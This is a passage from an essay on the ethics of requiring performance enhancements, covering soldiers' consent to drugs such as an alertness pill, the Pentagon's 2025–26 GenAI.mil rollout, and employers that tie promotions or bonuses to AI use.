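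Treating enlistment as consent to later enhancement stretches the meaning of consent. Mehlman points out in *Bioethics of military performance enhancement* that nobody could list every biomedical risk a recruit might face, and that a general warning would give the recruit too little information for informed consent. A recruit who joins on these terms has agreed to trust the armed forces' judgement. That may be a good reason to obey, but the recruit has not made a decision about any particular drug.

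Asking recruits for explicit consent would not help much. *The Interim Rule and Its Alternatives*, a chapter of RAND's study of the Gulf War waivers, describes how the conversation might go at a recruiting office. The recruiter probably has no medical training and has a motive to play down the risks. The recruit would be agreeing to take unknown drugs in a hypothetical war. If people who refused could still join, some would enlist for the benefits and avoid the danger. If refusing kept them out, the researchers expected some to answer, "OK, I'll sign anything to get in."

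The argument fails for conscripts, who never agreed to join. Suppose a volunteer and a conscript share the cab of a supply truck. If enlistment justifies the order to take the pill, the commander may order the volunteer to take it but not the conscript, although both face the same risks. An army that wants to order both needs another justification, and that justification would cover the volunteer too.

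Some volunteers had little more choice than conscripts. Latheef and Henschke accept that the argument is much weaker if recruiters exploited someone's poverty or lack of education. Volunteers also cannot usually change their minds after enlisting. Mehlman cites a congressional report which found that most of the vocal resistance to the anthrax vaccine came from the Reserve and National Guard. Their members could resign or seek a transfer, and many did. Staying was therefore some evidence that a reservist agreed. It is much weaker evidence of agreement from an active-duty soldier halfway through a four-year enlistment, because that soldier cannot easily leave.

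Harms that outlast service are another problem for the enlistment argument. A writer for Wavell Room, a British military website, asks whether people would be willing to serve if a brain implant might restrict their liberty afterwards, and removing it might leave them with reduced abilities and a lost sense of self. Accepting this is different from accepting the risk of lifelong wounds, as recruits already do, because armies try to prevent wounds but would fit the implant deliberately. Veterans also no longer owe obedience, so a promise to obey cannot justify what the device does to them ten years later. Mehlman wants commanders to count permanent effects against an order, and to let people reverse disfiguring enhancements before they leave.

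The alertness pill avoids this last problem because it wears off overnight. For a driver who enlisted freely, the promise to obey is a fair reason to cooperate with a safe drug that makes an ordinary duty less dangerous. But the commander still has to explain what the pill does.

### Wolfendale and Clarke's defence of paternalism

Wolfendale and Clarke's main argument does not depend on consent. They defend military paternalism, which means interfering with soldiers against their will on the grounds that it will benefit or protect them.

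Wolfendale and Clarke argue that armed forces need prompt obedience to coordinate many people in dangerous conditions. The forces also owe their members a duty of care, which includes keeping them fit and properly equipped whether or not each of them agrees. Unlike a patient, who usually risks only their own life by refusing treatment, a soldier who refuses protection may endanger comrades, who have to look after the casualty and fight without their help. For these reasons, most people accept that an army may order ordinary vaccines. Wolfendale and Clarke think that, to be consistent, we must also accept orders to take an experimental drug, as long as it is reasonable to believe that taking it is in the troops' interests.

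Two other ethicists, FitzPatrick and Zwanziger, object that this is not really paternalism, since armies protect soldiers' health partly for the sake of the group. Wolfendale and Clarke reply that a park ranger who stops a woman from climbing a dangerous mountain is still acting paternalistically, even if part of the motive is to spare her husband grief. But they add that concern for the group must not override concern for the individual, which rules out damaging some soldiers' health to improve the unit's results.

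Wolfendale and Clarke use the argument against two critics of the Gulf War waivers, the lawyer C. A. Milner and the bioethicist George Annas. Milner held that giving troops investigational drugs without consent made them "guinea pigs" and violated the Nuremberg Code. Wolfendale and Clarke answer that the Code covers experiments, and that the Pentagon gave the drugs to protect troops. Annas argued that a drug's investigational status matters more than the Pentagon's purpose. They reply by citing the Belmont Report, which states that a procedure is not automatically research just because it is new or untested.

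Critics might also argue that soldiers should not lose the rights they are fighting to protect, though soldiers already give up some freedom of speech and political activity. Critics could more carefully argue that soldiers keep rights that don't interfere with military work, such as religious practice, and should also keep the right to refuse experimental drugs. Wolfendale and Clarke reply that soldiers have already lost the right to refuse ordinary vaccines for the sake of military effectiveness. They think critics must either reject military paternalism as a whole or accept this part of it.

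A middle position is possible, because paternalism is easiest to defend when the person in charge knows better, and nobody may know much about an experimental drug. *Protecting Soldiers from Friendly Fire* (Annas, 1998) quotes 1997 Senate testimony by Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded US forces in the Gulf. He had thought the medicines were completely effective against nerve agents and had not known of the doubts about sarin. Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff during the war, testified that he had acted on the FDA's "full assurance" that the products were safe and effective. The FDA's own reviewers had been less sure of pyridostigmine. The military overrode the troops' judgement, although its most senior officers did not understand the drug's limits.

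Wolfendale and Clarke acknowledge that paternalistic organisations sometimes abandon their values when it suits them, and that outside monitoring only partly solves this. They do not allow compulsory experiments, and they class the Army's secret LSD tests as failures of its duty of care. That distinction is sound, but it did not help James Stanley, one of the soldiers tested.

They also cite a study of British troops who could choose whether to take the anthrax vaccine. Many found the sudden emphasis on consent troubling and said it made them more anxious about the vaccine. This anxiety is a drawback of asking for consent, but it does not mean the troops would have preferred an order, and many of them did not take the vaccine.

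### Could an army manage with more consent?

Wolfendale and Clarke suggest three ways to challenge military paternalism as a whole. The first is to argue that a less authoritarian force could fight just as well. George Orwell, who served with the militias in the Spanish Civil War, had little difficulty getting orders obeyed although everyone was supposed to be equal, and private military companies hire people who agree to each mission. The second is to argue that authoritarian armies are less effective than they appear. The psychologist Norman Dixon blamed British defeats such as the fall of Singapore partly on subordinates who would not question orders. The third is to argue that a rich country with few enemies might accept a weaker army in order to give its soldiers more freedom.

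Wolfendale and Clarke know of no country that would accept this last bargain today. Militias and contractors are also poor guides to a large conventional army. But the first challenge leads them to suggest that an army could explain the reasons and risks before a deployment or an unusually dangerous mission and let people refuse to go. It would not ask for consent again on the battlefield.

While the Gulf War waiver was being negotiated, a review board considered the botulinum vaccine and recommended a short spoken form of consent. According to minutes that Annas quotes, the board saw no reason to expect refusals. If a soldier at high risk did refuse, the commander could order the vaccination, or give the post to someone vaccinated and move the soldier elsewhere in the company. "No one need be evacuated because of refusal to be vaccinated," the minutes read. The board's view weakens the claim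 that a right to refuse would cripple a unit, at least if few people use it. A company in which half the soldiers refused, as they did when the anthrax vaccine became voluntary in 2005, would have much more trouble.

### From protection to enhancement

Wolfendale and Clarke wrote about drugs that protect the people who take them, but an enhancement may benefit only the army. The duty of care gives a commander a reason to order a vaccine, but not a drug that makes soldiers more aggressive. The argument can still apply to an enhancement that also makes soldiers safer, as the alertness pill does.

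Mehlman goes further and sees no reason to treat an order to use an enhancement differently from other dangerous orders, provided that it satisfies certain principles. The mission must require the risk, with no safer alternative, and the risk must be in proportion to the military advantage. The greater the risk, the more senior the person who decides must be. Commanders must look after their subordinates' welfare, and may not impose risks in a discriminatory way or as a punishment.

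By these standards, the commander may not order the pill if rested drivers are available. If none are, the case for an order depends on how the army uses the improvement. A driver who makes ten night trips a month can expect 0.4 serious errors a month without the pill and 0.2 with it. If the commander then schedules twenty trips, the figure returns to 0.4. The army moves twice as many supplies, but the driver is in as much danger as before and spends fewer nights in bed. The duty of care no longer supports the order, although the military advantage might.

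### Annas against Howe and Martin

Annas's argument about investigational status came out of a debate in 1991. Edmund Howe and Edward Martin took the Pentagon's side. Howe directed medical ethics programmes at the military's medical university, and Martin was the health official to whom the FDA later sent its critical letter of 1997. Annas and a colleague, Michael Grodin, replied to them. *What Uses of Drugs are Investigational?*, another chapter of the RAND study, quotes both sides at length.

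Howe and Martin repeated the Pentagon's argument that it aimed to protect troops, not to conduct research. They admitted "a small research dimension", since doctors would collect some data. Reviewers outside the Pentagon had also judged the likely benefits substantial and the risks extremely small.

Howe and Martin also argued that, in combat, preventing unnecessary harm to service members takes priority over every other value. Like Mendez, they thought the military could neither excuse soldiers who refused the drugs nor leave them unprotected. On this view, the military respects soldiers by keeping its promise to protect them and by telling them what it knows about the drugs, including side effects. They concluded that a right to refuse could not be justified even in principle.

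Annas and Grodin replied that the experimental nature of a drug determines whether soldiers must consent, whatever the intention of the person who gives it to them. Soldiers had long had to accept standard treatment or face a court-martial. But an Army legal ruling limited this to procedures that doctors had thoroughly tried and generally used. If the Pentagon had really considered the drugs ordinary treatment, it would not have needed an exemption. Annas and Grodin also rejected the comparison with protective equipment, arguing that a helmet can only protect, while an unproven vaccine may do more harm than the weapon it is meant to guard against. (Heavy equipment does exhaust the people who wear it, but its effects are easier to predict.)

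Another bioethicist, Arthur Caplan, warned that if intent determined whether a procedure was research or treatment, researchers could turn an experiment into treatment by changing their minds. The commander of the Desert Rock atomic exercise had done something similar by regarding it as training.

Robert Levine, a research ethicist at Yale, defended the Pentagon. He argued that "investigational" originally referred to a legal exemption that let companies send unapproved drugs across state lines for research, and only later came to describe the drugs themselves. RAND's researchers add that if uncertainty alone made a drug experimental, many newly approved drugs would count, because trials are often too small to reveal rare side effects.

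The two sides also disagreed about whether asking soldiers for consent was practical. Levine thought that collecting 500,000 signatures was possible but not reasonable. In a 1997 letter to the FDA, Annas, Grodin and Leonard Glantz answered that someone had to give every soldier the drug anyway and could explain it at the same time. They also noted that research rules for groups such as prisoners and children give them extra protection, whereas the Gulf War rule gave soldiers less protection than other adults had. The letter is less persuasive when it treats everyone who takes an investigational drug as a research subject, because that is the point in dispute.

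Howe and Martin are right that giving people a drug to protect them is not research merely because regulators have not approved it. But Annas's test has the practical advantage that an outside regulator decides a drug's status, so a commander cannot change it by redescribing the drug's purpose. The military also failed to meet Howe and Martin's own standard in the Gulf War, because they relied on it to inform the troops and in most cases it did not.

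The disadvantage of Annas's test is that it protects soldiers only until the drug is approved. If the alertness pill is approved for healthy drivers on Friday, the driver has a right to refuse it on Thursday but not on Saturday, although the pill has not changed. Even someone with good personal reasons for declining would lose the right. Howe and Martin would let the commander order the pill on either day in a war zone, provided that the driver knew the side effects and independent reviewers had found that the benefits greatly exceeded the risks. Their argument would not justify ordering an unapproved pill during a peacetime exercise.

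### A duty to decide well

Latheef and Henschke consider devices, such as brain stimulators, that might improve attention, memory or judgement. They compare soldiers with prisoners, who count as especially vulnerable in research ethics because they live under other people's authority. Soldiers face formal pressure from superiors and informal pressure from their team. A civilian can refuse a treatment in the privacy of a doctor's office, but a commander and a technical specialist may take part in a soldier's decision, and the rest of the unit may find out.

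All this makes it doubtful that a soldier who accepts a device does so freely. Latheef and Henschke also ask whether a soldier may refuse one. They reject the argument that soldiers owe enhancement to their future selves, who would make better decisions, because the enhanced soldier would be the same person and because current devices do not improve anyone enough to give the future self authority over the present one.

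Latheef and Henschke find another argument more convincing. Suppose a soldier can use a familiar weapon or a less familiar one that works equally well against the enemy but is less likely to kill civilians. The soldier ought to choose the safer weapon, even if it is less comfortable. Similarly, if a device would make soldiers better at distinguishing civilians from fighters, they ought to accept it. Critics might say that everyone would then have to accept moral enhancement, which seems absurd. Latheef and Henschke answer that most people do not make life-and-death decisions under such pressure.

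Latheef and Henschke attach demanding conditions to this duty. The device must reliably lead to better moral decisions, and a mere likelihood is not enough. Its side effects must not outweigh the benefit, which counts against amphetamines because they can cause aggression. It must be non-invasive and temporary. The soldier's job must involve the kind of life-and-death decisions that the device improves, and the soldier must have enlisted freely, knowing what service involves. Even then, they want safeguards, and they deny that soldiers lose all right to refuse.

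No brain device is known to meet the first condition. Stimulation did not significantly help Australian soldiers spot threats, and Latheef and Henschke cite research in which a commercial headset made working memory worse. Better attention would not guarantee better moral judgement, since it would also help a soldier who wanted to harm civilians.

The comparison with weapons gives soldiers a reason to accept a device, but it does not follow that a commander may force them to. People might have a duty to give blood in an emergency, but a hospital may not take it by force. If soldiers are as vulnerable as Latheef and Henschke believe, that is a reason to be cautious about giving their superiors more power over them. Latheef and Henschke could reply that armies already enforce the duty to use the right weapon, and that a removable headset is as much a military tool as a medical intervention.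 This reply is reasonable for a headset, but less so for a pill.

Whether the convoy driver has such a duty depends on what errors tired drivers make. If they run over pedestrians, the pill saves innocent lives, and the driver has a strong moral reason to take it. If they mostly make wrong turns, the argument hardly applies. In either case, the pill is not one of the non-invasive devices that Latheef and Henschke had in mind.

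### Making it easier to refuse

According to Mehlman, the US military bars superiors from influencing a subordinate's decision to join a research study and from being present when researchers ask for consent. An army could apply the same rule to enhancements. This would help a driver who finds it hard to refuse a captain face to face, but not if the captain receives a list of who is taking the pill.

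A doctor could conduct the interview instead, but Goodley warns that military doctors have obligations both to their patients and to the chain of command. One solution would be for the doctor to tell the captain only whether the driver is fit to drive that night.

Goodley also discusses "occupational consent", under which people may refuse an intervention but cannot then do the job. Surgeons who perform certain procedures need a hepatitis B vaccination, and scientists who spend the winter at Australian bases in Antarctica must have their appendix removed. Under such a rule, a driver who declined the pill would work by day. Goodley doubts that military enhancement would satisfy the British health and safety law that permits these arrangements. A simpler objection in the convoy case is that a driver who has slept does not need the pill. The commander should therefore exclude the driver only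 on nights when the driver is too tired, much as the Navy's Dexedrine form limits the question of fitness to a given mission.

The timing of the request matters too. RAND's researchers prefer asking before deployment, when the military knows which threats and drugs are relevant, to asking at enlistment or during basic training. They worry that free refusal would let people escape a war just before it began. Daytime driving largely avoids this, because the driver still deploys. Heames (2021), in a thesis on the British armed forces, recommends settling policy on cognitive enhancers while there is time to deliberate.

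Even genuine consent may not be enough. Mehlman holds that commanders remain responsible for disproportionate risks even when subordinates agree to them. Goodley would not let an army rely on drugs for routine missions to make up for poor planning or too few people. A planned mission could depend on them only if failure would matter strategically and the highest level had approved. Goodley's example is the RAF's 16-hour bombing flights to the Falklands in 1982. Goodley would also allow drugs that restore exhausted soldiers to their normal performance. The alertness pill might qualify on that ground, but so would almost any stimulant given to tired soldiers.

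Goodley's remaining exception is for unforeseen emergencies when lives are at stake and there is no alternative. Soldiers would have to try the drug in training first, with a medical professional setting the dose, and Goodley also wants ethical oversight from outside the armed forces. The case for ordering the driver to take the pill is strongest in such an emergency. Suppose a field hospital has run out of blood, the relief driver has fallen ill, and the only other driver is exhausted but has used the pill safely before. The commander could reasonably give the order, but would still have to tell the driver about the risks, record the dose and answer for the decision afterwards.

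## General-purpose AI for every member of the US military

In December 2025 the Pentagon gave about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to GenAI.mil, a website on the military's unclassified network where they can use commercial generative AI. This software writes text or computer code, summarises documents and answers questions when someone types a request. Unlike the convoy driver's pill, this aid to thinking needs no prescription, and users have no doctor to ask about it. The Secretary of Defense told everyone with access to use it every day.

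### The launch

On 9 December 2025, people logged on to their work computers and found a pop-up with a link and the words "I want YOU to use AI". *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, from the military technology news site DefenseScoop, quotes a senior Army official whose office wondered whether someone had hacked its computers. Lopez (2025), in the official news story *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, reports that some Pentagon employees suspected a cybersecurity test. An email from Pete Hegseth and posters of him pointing like Uncle Sam confirmed that the site was real.

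Hegseth's memorandum was titled "Harness Artificial Intelligence Now with GenAI". He expected all personnel to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", and wrote that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day".

DefenseScoop's sources, most of them anonymous, said the Pentagon had released no formal training or comprehensive guide. The War Department's press release (2025) had promised free training, and Lopez's story gave the address of an online course. Both accounts can be true, because the training was optional and many people heard they should use the tool before anyone had shown them how.

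### An order or an expectation?

A service member who wilfully disobeys an order can go to prison, so it matters whether Hegseth gave one. Under US military law, an order must be a specific mandate to do or not do something, and a general exhortation to do one's duty doesn't count. "Log in" is fairly specific, but "learn it" and "incorporate it into your workflows" are much vaguer. Hegseth named no tasks and set no number of hours, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that someone who had logged in once had then disobeyed. Most of the memorandum is best understood as a strong expectation from the top of the department.

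The people who received the December email understood it differently. One senior Army official told DefenseScoop that the platform came with "a department-level mandate", whereas earlier AI tools had felt more optional. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use it until someone explained which tasks it was for. "I don't feel forced to use it," he said. Official descriptions vary too. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez, September 2026) describes the email as "inviting" employees to try the software, then repeats Hegseth's line about what he expects.

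Hegseth gave organisations more definite instructions in a strategy he signed on 9 January 2026, which aims to make the military an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). It directs the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) to measure how much people use AI systems and what effect the systems have. Future funding for those systems is to depend mainly on the results. Budget officials are to review the funding of exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officers who plan exercises, or who run AI tools whose funding depends on use, now have a reason to push people towards AI without ordering them to use it.

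Hegseth also wanted his expectations to become "AI fitness standards" for the force. Soldiers who keep failing a physical fitness test can lose their careers, but the AI standards have no passing score. Most of them concern things an individual cannot control, such as how quickly the Pentagon installs new models.

The services' instructions vary in strength. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security but has access to GenAI.mil, used its *Deployment of Government Developed Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) to "urge all personnel" to use the site and other approved tools. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* (2026) "authorized" Marines to use GenAI.mil and left other approved systems available. The Navy used stronger language, calling GenAI.mil its "mandated" platform. According to ExecutiveGov's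 *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI*, the Navy required its commands to move their generative AI work there by 30 April 2026. The requirement covers which platform sailors use for generative AI, and a sailor who uses none apparently breaks no rule.

The clearest order so far, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026), requires every active-duty and reserve Marine to finish a 45-minute online class by 31 December 2026. Completion goes on each Marine's training record, where the unit can check it. Afterwards, Marines are supposed to have "an intrinsic motivation to continue their risk-informed experimentation with AI tools". An order can't create that motivation, even though it can make Marines take the class. The U.S. Navy's required training for all sailors in fiscal year 2026 did not include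 an AI course.

No public document sets a penalty for people who don't use GenAI.mil, gives them a usage quota, or makes AI use a factor in evaluations or promotions, though individual commanders may have unreported local rules. The published incentives are rewards. The Navy plans to recognise the people who save the most measurable time with AI, according to SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Navy*. In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, suggests giving junior troops promotion points for completing optional AI courses. This would put more pressure on people than a prize does, because soldiers compete for promotion and those who skipped the courses would fall behind those who took them.

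### How many people use it

The daily use Hegseth asked for is probably less common than the Pentagon's figures have sometimes suggested. On 12 June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). TechRadar's *‘Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* reported this as 1.5 million daily users. Eleven days later the CDAO (2026) announced that over 1.6 million people "have used" the platform in its first six months. If both statements were right, nearly everyone who had tried GenAI.mil was using it daily, which is hard to believe. Michael was probably giving the total number of people who had used it.

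James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, gave a more careful account in September, saying that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

By those figures, about one person in six was doing what Hegseth had asked nine months earlier. If the memorandum had ordered daily use, most of the department would have been disobeying it, with no reported consequences. They weren't necessarily refusing, though, since a mechanic or a guard may have little reason to open a chatbot.

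Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly at first. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports more than 800,000 unique users by 9 January, and DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* gives 1.1 million by early February. Kelley's (2026) *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* reports almost 1.7 million by 2 July. The total seemed to stay there for the rest of the summer.

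In the same week as Mazol's remarks, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a figure from another senior official. It conflicts with Mazol's total of 1.7 million, because a platform cannot have more users in a week than it has ever had. Mazol may have been repeating an old total, since *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) already put the figure at 1.7 million on 1 September. The Pentagon had added two popular models the day before, which could have attracted many new users. Alternatively, the higher figure may count log-ins instead of people.

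Officials often compare these totals with the 80,000 people who used generative AI before the launch. Michael dated that number to December 2025 and Mazol to the start of President Trump's second term, eleven months earlier. Either way, the comparison exaggerates the change. Some personnel told DefenseScoop that colleagues had already been using public chatbots for the same paperwork. GenAI.mil has also absorbed older tools. The Air Force is retiring its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, and in June the CDAO moved its search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents onto the new site. People who only want to look up a regulation may now be counted as GenAI.mil users.

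### New models and limited computing power

For almost nine months the only model on the site was a government version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, from Elon Musk's company. Anthropic's Claude was supposed to join them. Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded freedom to use it for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A federal judge ruled the designation illegal in late August, but Claude was still not on the site when the other two models were added.

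Users have also built AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision. They had built 100,000 by April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), and hundreds of thousands by June. Mazol said the Pentagon would also put the latest models on its secret and top-secret networks, where mistakes could matter more than in routine paperwork.

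Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, told the conference where Mazol spoke, "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me." He was worried that there is not enough computing power to run it all. He wants the department to choose models that suit each task. Choosing them would be easier if the department stopped treating daily use by everyone as a goal in itself.

### How much time it saves

Michael's favourite example is a report to Congress, which he said GenAI.mil could draft in five hours instead of 200 once staff had loaded the relevant papers. The Pentagon had to send Congress about 1,400 reports in 2020, so even a much smaller saving would free many people for other work. But Michael also said that only a handful of people read these reports, which leaves few people to catch mistakes. Fortune (2026) judged in June that "the jury is out" on whether the work was any good.

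Users describe more modest gains. An infantry corporal told DefenseScoop that he used the software to draft standing procedures for his company. He said its output included points he had not considered and that his superiors praised the result. Shaele Baker, who handles purchasing at a Navy weapons range, used AI to rebuild a slow approval process and estimated that her small team could now do the work of one 30% larger. These accounts are believable because both people knew their jobs well enough to tell whether the software had helped.

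None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison. The Navy has asked its staff to record the time they save and to extrapolate from it. People who hope for recognition have a reason to round up, and a colleague may have to spend the hour saved in drafting on checking the result. The CDAO gave no data with its statement that users have cut "many tasks from months to days".

### Errors, lost skills and blame

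The most specific complaint about accuracy came from a defence official, who told DefenseScoop that Gemini appeared to draw on stored web pages unless the user turned this off, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy". The official's main point was that beginners would not know the setting existed. The Pentagon had said that the connection to Google Search "dramatically reduces" invented answers. A web search can supply a fact that a model lacks, but a soldier writing from official doctrine needs the doctrine itself rather than a website's version of it.

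A reservist who used the tool to write 60-day training plans found the plans acceptable, though they lacked doctrinal terms and contained some "AI slop". He could spot these flaws because he already knew what a training plan should contain. Others worried that troops would never learn to write or plan if software did it from the start. Checking would then get worse over time, because the people responsible for catching errors would be less able to recognise them. Nobody has yet measured whether this is happening in the armed forces.

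Burke is more concerned about leaders. Busy supervisors tend to put off evaluations and counselling, and subordinates who get their feedback from a chatbot may conclude that they are not a priority. Chatbots also tend to agree with the user. Senior officers already hear less disagreement as they rise, and Burke warns that they now have a "yes man" available at any hour. His evidence is mostly anecdotal, but he has a point that rank protects generals from correction in a way it doesn't protect privates. Annett and Giordano, at the National Defense University, argue that the wider push to integrate AI is changing who has the authority to make decisions.

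Some personnel asked DefenseScoop who would be to blame if AI put an error into the safety assessment for a rifle range and someone got hurt. The Marine Corps says the user is accountable for anything made with the system. That rule is sensible for a memo the user can read through in ten minutes, but it is harder on a lieutenant whose commander wants the work done as fast as AI allows, because the lieutenant would be accountable for mistakes they had no time to find.

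### What users know about risk and logging

A banner on the site lists what users may and may not share, and the software reminds them to check its answers. The Marine Corps tells its members that output may be "inaccurate, biased, or incomplete", that the site keeps chat histories, and that they must not enter classified, health or personally identifiable information.

It is much less clear who can read those histories. In December, several service members asked DefenseScoop where their questions went and whether companies would train models on them. The Pentagon did not answer the site's detailed questions before publication. OpenAI, at least, does not train models on data from the military version of ChatGPT, which keeps that data in its own environment. Burke points out that a standard banner already warns users of government systems that their communications are not private. He also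 notes that members of the public can request records from those systems, and he advises against typing anything into GenAI.mil that one wouldn't want to read in a newspaper. Hegseth's strategy requires usage metrics but doesn't specify whether a commander may see how often a particular person logs in. With individual records, a superior could check whether someone was meeting what is otherwise a vague expectation to use AI.

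### Opting out, and why no medical consent rule applies

GenAI.mil has no formal opt-out, and so far nobody seems to have needed one. The Air Force leader who disliked it simply didn't use it. It is harder to avoid being affected by other people's use. Troops told DefenseScoop that they were drafting performance reviews with the software. The rules require reviewers to remove identifying details first, but the published rules don't require them to ask or tell the person under review. The infantry corporal, who liked the tool for paperwork, did not want officers to let it make decisions for them in wartime, when his life might depend on their judgement, but he can't opt out of their using it that way.

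The American law that lets service members refuse an unapproved product covers drugs and vaccines. Software doesn't enter the body, so it also falls outside the French committee's body barrier. The FDA regulates some software as a medical device, but only when its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, not for drafting memos. Legally, GenAI.mil is equipment, and a soldier has no more right to refuse it than to refuse a radio. For most uses that seems reasonable, since anyone can close the program. The comparison with a radio is weaker if soldiers lose skills by relying on the software, because those skills would not return when they stopped using it.

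Research rules come closer to applying. Hegseth's strategy calls for "continuous field experimentation", in which troops try AI tools and report back within days. Trying out a product to improve it does not usually count as research under the Belmont Report. But if Army psychologists randomly assigned 200 lieutenants to write their plans with or without GenAI.mil for a year, then tested how well each group could plan unaided, that would be research. The Pentagon would normally need each lieutenant's consent for the study, though it needed none to give them the software.

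## AI use as a condition of civilian jobs

Like the military, civilian employers do not need their staff's consent to introduce a chatbot, and some have gone further than Hegseth did with GenAI.mil. From mid-2025, large companies began to count AI use in performance reviews and promotion decisions, and at least one dismissed employees who had not signed up to use AI. Civilian employees do not face prison for refusing, but they can lose a bonus, a promotion or their job.

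### Four company requirements

In June 2025 Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer division, told managers in an email that "using AI is no longer optional". According to HR Grapevine (2025), she wanted them to make AI use part of their "holistic reflections on an individual's performance and impact". *‘No Longer Optional’* (Davis, 2025) reports that managers were to include the time employees spent on AI tools, which is easier to measure than impact. Microsoft was still only considering a formal metric, and neither account mentions a set penalty or an exemption, so the requirement probably varied with how keen each manager was on AI.

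Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had a clearer rule and a much harsher penalty. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, told engineers to sign up for AI coding assistants by the end of the week, though he added that they didn't have to use the tools every day "until we do some training" (Business Today, 2025). Anyone who missed the deadline had to attend a meeting on Saturday. Armstrong accepted a recent trip as a good reason for not signing up, but fired those who had no good reason (Fortune, 2025). He remembered only "a couple people" who had not signed up, so few can have been fired. He later called the approach "heavy-handed". Signing up takes a few minutes and commits an engineer to very little, so these people lost their jobs for ignoring an instruction rather than for working badly without AI.

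In February 2026, the consultancy Accenture told its senior managers and associate directors that they would have to use AI regularly to win promotion to leadership roles, according to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026). It had started to record how often some senior staff logged in to the tools each week. HCAMag's *Accenture ties AI use to leadership promotions* adds that the policy did not cover employees in 12 European countries. The Decoder's *Accenture ties promotions to AI tool usage* reports that some employees called the tools "broken slop generators". If they were right, the policy rewarded people for using bad software. Log-in counts also don't show whether a manager relies on a tool or only opens it.

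Meta's requirement affected pay. In November 2025 its head of people, Janelle Gale, told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026 (HR Grapevine's *‘Core priority’* (2025)). In January Fortune (2026) described a new review system that would sort employees into four groups and multiply their bonuses accordingly. Meta also tracked how many tokens each engineer used. Tokens are the short pieces of text that AI models process and that AI companies charge for. *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定* (龙), an article on a Chinese financial news site, puts token use and AI-assisted coding among hundreds of indicators in the company's performance system. None of these accounts describes an exemption.

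Some Chinese employers set quotas for AI use. Huxiu's *AI使用纳入绩效考核* (2026) describes an internet company in Shenzhen where AI has to generate more than 80% of a programmer's code, and a shortfall affects the programmer's quarterly rating. At another company, AI had to produce more than 40% of a designer's images each month. Designers there also had to deliver 18 AI-made stickers a week, double their previous workload, and they sometimes generated dozens of versions to get one they could use.

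Judged against a moral baseline, most of this pressure is not coercion, because an employer may normally decide which tools its staff use at work. Employees have a stronger complaint when the employer measures their use of the tool instead of their work. A consultant who writes every report unaided and has happy clients is doing the work the company sells, and could reasonably object to being judged on log-ins.

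### Pressure without a rule

Employees can feel obliged to use AI even when their employer says usage won't affect their reviews. Amazon told staff this about their token consumption, but several told the Financial Times they worried that managers watched it anyway, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools (Fortune (2026)). A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that they had inflated their own use to avoid being seen near the bottom of an internal leaderboard, rather than to reach the top.

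An employee, not management, created Meta's most famous leaderboard. It ranked about 85,000 people by how many tokens they used, and in one 30-day period it recorded more than 60 trillion tokens, or roughly 700 million per person.

Rivalry can push people to adopt AI even without a leaderboard. Suppose two workers, Ana and Ben, share a bonus of 10 according to how much each produces. If both use AI or neither does, they get 5 each. If only one uses it, that person produces far more and gets 9. The table shows each worker's share, minus 2 for anyone who uses AI, to account for the time spent learning it, checking its output and worrying about losing old skills.

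| | Ben declines | Ben adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana declines | Ana 5, Ben 5 | Ana 1, Ben 7 |
| Ana adopts | Ana 7, Ben 1 | Ana 3, Ben 3 |

Ana does better by adopting whether Ben declines (7 rather than 5) or adopts (3 rather than 1). The same is true for Ben, so both adopt and get 3, although each would have got 5 if neither had adopted. Promising each other to abstain would not help much, because either could gain by breaking the promise. Nobody has threatened either of them, and their manager may never have mentioned AI.

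The result depends on the bonus staying at 10. If two people using AI produce enough to raise it to 16, each gets 8 and keeps 6 after the cost of 2. Ana is under as much pressure as before, because she would still be left with 1 if she alone declined, but now both gain from giving in. Pressure on a worker to adopt AI therefore does not by itself show that adopting it harms them.

In this example the workers benefit only if the shared bonus exceeds 14. Whether it does depends on how much more they produce and how much of the increase their employer passes on. A company could double its output and do very well while keeping the bonus at 10, which would leave Ana and Ben with 3 each. A company that decides in advance how many people can receive its top rating creates much the same contest, however much the whole staff improves.

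### The earlier debate about drugs at work

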